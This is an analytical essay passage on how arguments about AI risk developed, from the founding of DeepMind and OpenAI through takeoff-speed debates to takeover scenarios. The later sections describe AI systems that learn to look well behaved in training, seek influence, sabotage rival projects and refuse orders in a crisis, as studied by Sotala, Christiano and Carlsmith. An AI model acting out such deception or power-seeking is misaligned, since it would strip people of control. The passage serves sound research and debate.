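Legg clearly took the danger seriously, but that does not show he helped to found DeepMind because of it. Hassabis had studied neuroscience because he wanted to understand intelligence and build it, which is reason enough to start an AI company. The founders' worries are easier to see in DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google, when they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses, neither of which they would have needed if they were interested only in the price.

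### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

The evidence for OpenAI is more direct, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces one from 25 May 2015, in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that it would therefore be better if Google were not the first to build it. This reasoning only works if being first matters a great deal, as it does in step 3. In the weeks before OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December, Altman proposed that the release of any technology that might endanger humanity should require its board's approval.

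Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In February 2016, he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

The founders then found that they would need billions of dollars for computers. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a July 2017 email in which the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI. One item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Another founder, Greg Brockman, suggested that OpenAI should become a business in 2018 and eventually a government project.

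Musk wanted a majority of the shares and full control of the new business. Sutskever and Brockman refused in an email, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, because he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

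In this version of the argument, the machine obeys its owners, and the owners are the danger. The argument needs steps 1 to 4, because nobody could become a dictator by controlling one of many similar systems. Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over the company at the time and had their own reasons for keeping control from Musk. But they treated the possibility of an AGI dictatorship as common ground, which suggests that all three took it seriously.

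Musk left the board in 2018 and later sued, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The judge had made clear that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the founders' fears were reasonable or whether OpenAI stayed true to them.

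The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 responded to those fears with a public promise. It warns that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

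An ordinary company would not promise to help a competitor win, so the clause is unusually good evidence of the argument's influence. The clause also shows how much OpenAI's plan depended on a recognisable finishing line and a single leader. If several companies stay close and improve their systems gradually, it is hard to tell when the promise applies. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

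### Did the warning help start the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind to find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The post was partly a joke at the expense of a prominent critic, but it is consistent with Altman's emails and blog posts from 2015. Yudkowsky has also blamed OpenAI for the race, writing in 2021 that its launch had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among AI developers.

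In his first email to Musk, Altman gave the founders' justification for trying to build AGI themselves. If somebody was going to build it anyway, careful people would do no harm by joining in and might do some good by winning. Brockman hoped that OpenAI could enter the field as a "neutral group" and shift attention towards humanity winning, according to *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI was not the first serious contestant, since Google already owned DeepMind and had a second large AI laboratory.

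But their answer assumes that a new competitor will not make the others hurry, and that it will stay careful even if caution means losing the lead. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put both assumptions in doubt, because Google and others rushed to release their own products. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety had founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Distrust of whoever might win had thus helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The added competition made a single winner less likely but, according to the Oxford model of 2013, may also have raised the risk of an accident.

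The argument probably affected who joined the race, and how early, more than whether the race happened. Neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and the graphics processors that made this possible kept getting faster. Google, Facebook and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to invest. Without the argument, OpenAI might not have existed, but Google's researchers would still have published the design behind modern language models in 2017. The argument's influence is clearest in decisions that gave up money or control, such as OpenAI's choice to begin as a nonprofit. Buying more chips is weaker evidence, even when someone justified it in an email by the need for safe AGI, because any ambitious AI company would have bought them.

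### A movement and its critics

Some critics think the race has deeper ideological causes. Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace the goal of building AGI to a group of overlapping movements that includes Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly to what people should do now. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that people building AGI use the language of safety to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can test such systems properly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds, drawing on their work, that fear of an apocalypse has encouraged members of these movements to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it.

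The historical links are real. Yudkowsky and Bostrom met on the Extropian list, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to it in 1996. The emails between Altman and Musk also show how the fear of a bad winner turned into a plan to win. But the links do not show that everyone who worries about AI shares one ideology. Turing and Good made the first two steps of the argument decades before most of these movements existed.

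In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label captures assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects to treating them as a single creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share a belief in elections and agree on little else. Brennan also argues that the main disagreement is factual. A person who expects AI to threaten human extinction within 30 years has reason to worry about it whatever they think of the distant future.

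In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four activities that helped spread these ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They describe a typical route in which a computer science student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. They found that the activities reinforced one another and that members of the community had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Funding also helped, particularly in 2022, when a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large grants before his business collapsed.

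A community like this can mistake agreement among friends for evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that it relies on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their work in a form outsiders can check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, the field escaped some of academia's faults but may also have lost some of its strengths. These are good reasons to check the community's claims carefully, but not to think them false, because people can learn true beliefs from their friends as easily as false ones.

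Much of this community's research no longer depends on the early argument. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities. That paper turned broad worries into problems that researchers could study on existing systems, such as harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing its task. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. The paper refers to Bostrom's work but says that accidents can be discussed usefully without invoking such extreme scenarios. The early argument helped bring people and money to these problems, but a company selling cleaning robots would have had to solve them anyway.

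## Would one project pull far ahead, and why did many researchers come to doubt it?

The economist Robin Hanson disputed step 3 in 2008, and by about 2020 many people who worked on AI safety shared his doubts. They still expected AI to improve very fast, but fairly smoothly and in several companies or countries at once, which would leave nobody far ahead. No single discovery changed their minds, and many of them still thought there was a sizeable chance that one project would pull far ahead.

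### What a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the best AI becomes about a thousand times more capable during takeoff (ten doublings), and one project begins six months before its nearest rival. If both projects' AIs double in capability at the same steady rate, the table shows the leader's largest advantage.

| Length of takeoff | Time per doubling | How many times as capable as its rival the leader becomes |
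|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 year | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 10 weeks | 6 |
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 32 |
| 3 months | 9 days | 1,000 |

A six-month lead hardly matters if takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before its rival starts and can use its advantage in that time.

These figures leave out anything the rival learns from the leader. In practice companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and sometimes steal each other's secrets. A ten-year takeoff gives them far more time to do so, which makes a lead harder to keep as well as less valuable.

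### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which the two argued about this question on a shared blog five years earlier. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.) They agreed that growth might speed up enormously but disagreed about whether this would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title for one of Hanson's posts, and the phrase also describes the whole debate.

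Hanson started from the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every thousand years once they farmed, and every fifteen years once they had industry. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 65 times faster again. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

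Hanson then asked how unequal the gains from each change had been. The earliest ancestors of present-day life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth. The first farmers and the first industrial countries also gained an advantage over their neighbours, but a much smaller one, and he thought the main reason was that useful information had begun to leak more easily. He expected this to continue.

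Hanson listed more than a dozen conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads tend to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when each win makes the next one easier, and small when competitors can copy each other or share technical standards. Trade also reduces leads, because a company that buys parts and ideas from others enriches its suppliers as it grows.

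Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any small group could have improved itself into a commanding position, this one should have. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

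Hanson took a similar view of AI. He agreed with the researcher Douglas Lenat about the importance of knowledge. Lenat had decided in the 1980s that machines learned slowly because they knew so little, and his Cyc project employed people to enter common-sense facts by hand. If an AI's ability comes mostly from a huge stock of content, a clever new design is not enough to put one project far ahead, and projects that share or trade their content will outdo one that works alone.

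Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was extending the wrong graph, because it showed what human brains had achieved, and those brains had barely changed since the invention of farming. Natural selection had also improved animals for hundreds of millions of years but had rarely improved its own methods, sexual reproduction being one exception. An AI that could redesign itself could also improve the way it made improvements. Yudkowsky expected it either to run out of improvements quickly or to accelerate sharply, and thought anything in between would require an unlikely coincidence.

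Human evolution was Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design could matter more than accumulated content. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, but telling one to test its ideas by experiment won't make it a scientist. Humans also left chimpanzees behind without needing to trade with them. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of conditions and added how quickly a competitor's output helps it produce more. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not.

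The comparison supports the idea of a threshold, but it is weaker evidence for a single winner. Many early humans had much the same brain, and no individual or tribe ruled the rest because of it. To dominate the others, one AI project would have to cross the threshold well before its rivals and then improve too quickly for them to follow. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had offered a new, untested theory of growth without yet explaining what it implied about inequality.

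They also disagreed about evidence. Hanson wanted precedents, and could not recall a small team that had suddenly become powerful by rapidly improving its own tools. Yudkowsky didn't expect to find one, since nobody had yet built a machine that could redesign itself, and he asked instead what kind of change was coming. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might reduce the economy's doubling time only to about seven years, because the drugs would leave the brain much as it was, but he saw no reason to expect growth to follow the old trend once an AI could improve itself.

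New evidence did little to narrow the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple design could replace much accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go was one narrow task and that most jobs require far more knowledge of the world.

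### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual progress. In his 2014 exchange with other readers of Bostrom's book, he said that AI was not exceptional unless it changed very rapidly. He also described how a small company might win. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. But this would have to surprise nearly everyone. If investors and governments saw it coming, they would buy into the company, build their own or take its assets by force.

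In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes even Christiano's slow takeoff as "extremely rapid by historical standards". Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

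His main reason was that people usually build a mediocre version of a technology before an excellent one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his expectation that AI able to produce 50% annual growth would arrive some years before AI able to produce 100%. By the time anyone had a system that could transform the economy in a year, the world would already have changed a great deal, and any leading project would have many powerful rivals using systems almost as good.

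The word "slow" caused confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff may bring superintelligence sooner, because moderately capable AI would start to speed up research earlier. Yudkowsky (2021) objected to a similar argument in Christiano's essay. He thought people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI to have large effects later in calendar time, even if those effects came earlier relative to superintelligence.

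Daniel Kokotajlo had a different objection, that world output might be a poor guide to danger. AI could become good enough at research, hacking or persuasion to take control before it had much effect on the economy, and then Christiano's first doubling might never happen. The test measures how smoothly the economy changes, so it is relevant to step 3 only if economic and strategic power grow together.

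Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance after several years of arguing against it, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### How often do technologies jump?

If large jumps are common in other technologies, a jump in AI needs little special explanation. AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the size of ships, the height of buildings and the production of books. It counted a jump as "substantial" if it was worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as "large" if it was worth at least a hundred. It found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear to predict what would come next. Only 14 jumps were both large and clearly out of line with the earlier trend, and all 14 came from ten events.

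Of the trends, 32% contained at least one of these 14 jumps. That overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find them. On average, a trend had one such jump every thousand years, which would mean a chance of about 3% in any thirty-year period. But the average includes long periods of ancient history, and nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, so the chance for a modern technology is probably higher.

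*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count with looser standards, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. AI has a mixed record. When the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest in 2012, AI Impacts found no jump in accuracy equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, though it had only two earlier years of results to compare.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that several of the ten events had gradual causes. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough to cross it. All the earlier gains in speed then appeared in the record at once. AI might make a similar jump if a system that can do 95% of a job is of little use until it can do the rest.

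Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the early argument. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy, needed a minimum amount of material to work, and cost the United States about $23 billion in 2018 prices. Most of the other nine events gave nobody much power. The Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier one, apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and was so slow that a ship could have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons came close to giving one country a decisive strategic advantage, and the American monopoly lasted four years.

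*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect few jumps in progress in a field where many people are already working hard. If an AI system needs several components, a breakthrough in one soon leaves another as the obstacle. If different components can do the same job, overall progress is the sum of many small contributions, and the surprises tend to cancel out. The paper also acknowledges Yudkowsky's argument that self-improving AI might accelerate so much that the result would look like a jump anyway. Past technologies such as ships and bridges can't settle that question, because they didn't help to design their successors.

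If a jump did occur, it could severely affect competition. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a company that suddenly gets more than a decade ahead of everyone else in cyber attack and defence. Lawsuits and lost customers usually push companies to make products safer after something goes wrong, but they might come too late to restrain such a company.

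### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly difficult to identify events on which their predictions differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling of the world economy was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. But he could not win a bet against such a doubling until the world was about to end.

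They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level under contest conditions by 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least a 16% chance. Christiano said that if it happened he might raise his probability of a "hard", or very abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%.

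AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI tested an experimental model under the same rules as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Both systems solved the same five of the six problems and failed on the hardest. Christiano agreed that the gold-medal forecast had come true.

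Yudkowsky had thought an AI twice as likely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as Christiano did. When one did, someone who had trusted the two men equally should have come to favour Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, they should have favoured Christiano by only 52% to 48%. But Christiano had written in advance that the question mainly tested his intuitions about an unfamiliar field. Few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, so there was hardly a trend for an AI to break. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do.

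The result also doesn't support step 3. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, so progress was faster than they expected, but two companies got the same score at the same contest.

### Can one project win a slow takeoff?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI development would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects improving together. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

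Kokotajlo argued from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes from one decade would have easily beaten those of thirty years before. He thought that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. (One reader replied that its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them.) Kokotajlo reasoned that if a lead of thirty years was enough then, three years should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and about four months when it is a hundred times faster.

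A project might gain such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while investors funded it. Kokotajlo doubted that spying would speed up as much as research. Soviet agents had worked inside the American atomic bomb project, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks reduce this to six months midway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

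Kokotajlo later found that he had made a more serious mistake, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose every project gains ten new ideas a year, and the leader has thirty that nobody else knows. The next project needs three years to catch up. If research then becomes ten times faster, that project gains a hundred ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need three hundred secret ideas.

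It could collect them if it made all its discoveries itself and kept them secret. But if nine-tenths of its new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration helps everyone equally, and the leader's advantage in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that domination becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread, which was close to the opposite of his original argument. He still thought a company responsible for 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate.

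Christiano had also criticised the essay, arguing that a project that sells its technology can spend the income on more computers and research, while one that hoards it depends on outside funding. In an economy growing explosively, even a rich backer would soon have little money compared with the companies that trade. Kokotajlo answered that a government could avoid this problem by funding a secret project with taxes on the whole economy. That makes a state a more plausible winner of a slow takeoff than a start-up, although a major state would already begin with a large share of the world's power.

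### How opinion changed

By then other researchers were re-examining the early argument as a whole. Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a talk in 2018 called *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* He favoured more work on AI risk, but thought the arguments behind it had received too little detailed scrutiny to justify many people's confidence in them.

In a 2020 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel criticised what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world looks much as it does today until somebody switches on a single, extremely capable AI. He expected AI to take over tasks piece by piece, so that narrower systems would transform society before any one system could do everything. He also thought engineers would have to improve an AI's goals as they improved its abilities, because a capable system that pursues the wrong thing is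 of little use. Working on both together gives engineers a chance to discover mistakes early, but this helps less if a system only appears to share their goals.

Eric Drexler, whose 1986 work on nanotechnology had given steps 3 and 4 a physical basis, proposed an alternative to the single machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each do a limited job and then stop. A company that wants a new drug might use one system to suggest molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to plan the tests. AI research would consist of such services too, so AI could greatly accelerate its own development without any system rewriting itself. Together the services might surpass people at everything, but none would be an agent with long-term plans of its own.

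In Drexler's model, an intelligence explosion doesn't require one self-improving mind, which removes a common reason for expecting a single winner. Critics replied that customers would want agents that could manage a whole project, since a person who has to coordinate dozens of AI services slows everything down. AI companies now sell such agents. Even in Drexler's model, one company or government could own most of the services.

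In a 2019 essay, Tom Adamczewski examined which conclusions depended on a sudden jump. Besides the treacherous turn, he named the claims that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. He noted that Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a jump but still worried about alignment, as Christiano did in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Other writers had shifted their focus to dangers such as misuse and war. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and Adamczewski asked researchers to say which ones actually motivated them.

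Readers of the essay pointed out that someone could think a jump unlikely and still consider it the danger most worth preparing for. Others have questioned how much *Superintelligence* relied on a jump. Bostrom devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes, and his claims about the goals of intelligent machines do not require a single winner. But without a single winner, it is harder to defend his conclusion that people would get only one chance to set those goals correctly.

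A survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett gives some idea of what researchers thought. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 people who researched AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. One was Bostrom's scenario of a single dominant superintelligence, two came from *What failure looks like*, and the others included war and deliberate misuse.

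The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. The early argument had therefore become one possibility among several, even in the community that had grown up around it. The survey, published in 2021, recorded opinion at only one time, so it can't show how many people had changed their minds. It also doesn't show how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was.

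People who lived through the change describe it differently. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who said that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". He thought the newer arguments had little in common with Bostrom's. The essay argues that researchers had become less confident of a sudden jump but had kept most of their other assumptions. Christiano, for instance, agreed with Yudkowsky that progress would be explosive once AI reached human level, and disagreed mainly about how much the world would change before then.

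The essay is persuasive on steps 1 and 2, since both sides expected machines to far exceed human ability fairly soon after reaching it. On step 3, the two sides differ in what they have to plan for, as well as in how confident they are. Someone who expects a single project to win will want to make that project safe or stop it, while someone who expects dozens of powerful systems to arrive together has to consider how those systems will interact and how people will keep any influence over them.

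The older view remains influential in discussions of national strategy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one camp as believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, even with a small lead, because they will be the first to set off an intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is less likely than supporters of a race suppose. Slow progress in robotics may delay the manufacture of new weapons, and competitors who have fallen behind can still respond. A government that expected to lose everything in a few months would have little reason to wait before trying to steal the leader's software or sabotage its data centres.

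## Can machines take power without a sudden jump or a single winner?

If people came to depend on AI systems to run much of the economy and the armed forces, those systems could take control after years of steady progress, even if none was far ahead of the others. Between 2018 and 2021, the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala, Paul Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaced steps 2 to 4 of the early argument with weaker claims of this kind. The version with fast progress has returned since 2025, and Christiano now accepts much of it.

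### Catastrophe without world domination

Step 4 requires a lead large enough to rule the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, pointed out that an AI could do terrible harm with a much smaller lead. He called this lower standard a "major strategic advantage", meaning enough technology and other resources to threaten a global catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. An AI that released a deadly germ and was destroyed in the chaos would meet this standard without ever ruling the world.

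Such an AI would not have to be superintelligent. It might be brilliant at designing germs, breaking into computers or manipulating people, and ordinary at everything else. Sotala called these abilities "crucial capabilities". How good an AI would have to be at them depends on the world's defences, since a new germ is less dangerous to a country that can make a vaccine in a week. Sotala's focus on specific abilities also answers critics who say that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence is not a single quantity.

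A treacherous turn might also come sooner if there were several AIs. If two were preparing to take over, either might attack early despite poor odds, because it would risk losing everything by letting the other move first. Sotala imagined "wars of the desperate AIs", in which many systems of moderate ability turn on people and do enormous damage before anyone contains them. Some of these systems might only want to protect themselves from stronger AIs.

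An AI's owners might also release it, either to keep up with competitors or because they trusted it, so it would not always have to escape. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google grows ever more powerful by following a strategy AI's advice, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages rival projects.

Sotala's argument is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe. The true total would probably be lower, because real routes aren't independent and good security would block several at once. A catastrophe that killed ten million people would not be an existential one. The survivors would know what AI could do and might stop building it, but Sotala feared that the turmoil would make cooperation harder and help a later AI do even more damage.

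### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world in which companies, governments and armies have used AI widely for years. He thought failure would probably not come from a powerful AI that took its makers by surprise and quickly gained a decisive advantage.

The first half of the essay is about goals that are easy to measure. A political campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano argued that machine learning would make people far better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. A police force that used AI to reduce reported crime might end up hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Companies that used it to raise profits might end up manipulating their customers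 and regulators.

People would notice such problems at first and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without help from AI, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people would get richer for a while, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. This half of the essay doesn't require any machine to seek power. Later writers developed the idea as gradual disempowerment.

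The second half is about machines that do seek power. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because a good score gets it released and trusted. Testing for good behaviour might only teach such a system to appear well behaved.

Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking systems would appear. Many goals give a system reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range match what its makers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to pretend. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort.

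These systems would behave well as long as people could replace them. Their incentives would change once society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then trigger such a failure. A few systems would stop following orders, which would make the crisis worse and lead others to do the same. Each would be responding to the same opportunity, so they would not need a leader or a shared plan. People could also lose control without violence, if generals gave an order, found that the machines ignored it, and had only other machines to enforce it.

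This is a treacherous turn by many systems at once, in which people's dependence on AI replaces steps 3 and 4. One objection is that people would see smaller failures and stop handing over control. Christiano answered that relying less on machines would be expensive, and that engineers who fixed small failures quickly might prevent the medium-sized ones that would alarm people. It is harder to explain why AIs that did share people's goals would not help to stop the others. He warned that training might also produce influence-seekers among the systems meant to catch them, but this doesn't show that most of those systems would seek influence.

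### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith set out the fear of power-seeking machines as a numbered argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, his 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to predict what power would let them do. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true.

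| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
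| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 1 is a weaker claim than step 1, because it doesn't require the systems to match people at everything. The case for premise 2 is that systems able to plan and act are more useful than ones that only answer questions.

Premise 3 concerns the alignment problem. Developers can reward only what they can observe, and they find it hard to check what goals a system has learned. The premise also requires that misaligned systems look good enough for people to use, since otherwise nobody would release them. Carlsmith thought the premise was more likely false than true.

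Premise 4 requires the systems to act on their bad goals, and premise 5 requires people to fail to stop them. Neither assumes an intelligence explosion or a leading project, since many systems in different places could together take power. Carlsmith rates premise 6 as nearly certain because a permanent loss of control over the future is close to what people mean by an existential catastrophe.

The figures also imply an 8% chance (the product after premise 4 minus the product after premise 5) that misaligned systems do more than $1 trillion of damage and people then regain control. Carlsmith therefore thought a huge but survivable disaster more likely than a complete takeover. Such a disaster would warn people of the danger, which does not happen in the early argument.

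In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. A reader in late 2026 might reach a similar figure in a different way. Companies now sell AI agents and are competing to make them more capable, so the first two premises look close to certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10%.

### Should anyone multiply the premises?

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report in 2021 and objected that long chains of premises tend to produce probabilities that are too low. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him an even chance at each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate who had survived five stages would have been strong, with much better than even odds at the sixth.

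The error can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is safe. Each premise then has a 65% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives an 8% chance that all are true. The correct answer is 27%, the average of 53% for the dangerous world and 0.4% for the safe one. Someone who learns that the first few premises are true should conclude that the world is probably dangerous and raise the probabilities of the rest.

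Carlsmith correctly asked for each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true. The objection is that people seldom adjust their estimates enough for that assumption. He may have done so, however, so we can't tell from the objection alone whether his figure was too low, or by how much.

The chain also covers only disasters caused by power-seeking AI. Sotala's germ-making AI might kill hundreds of millions of people without planning to disempower anyone, and a person using an obedient machine might do the same. The total danger from AI must therefore be at least as high as Carlsmith's 5%.

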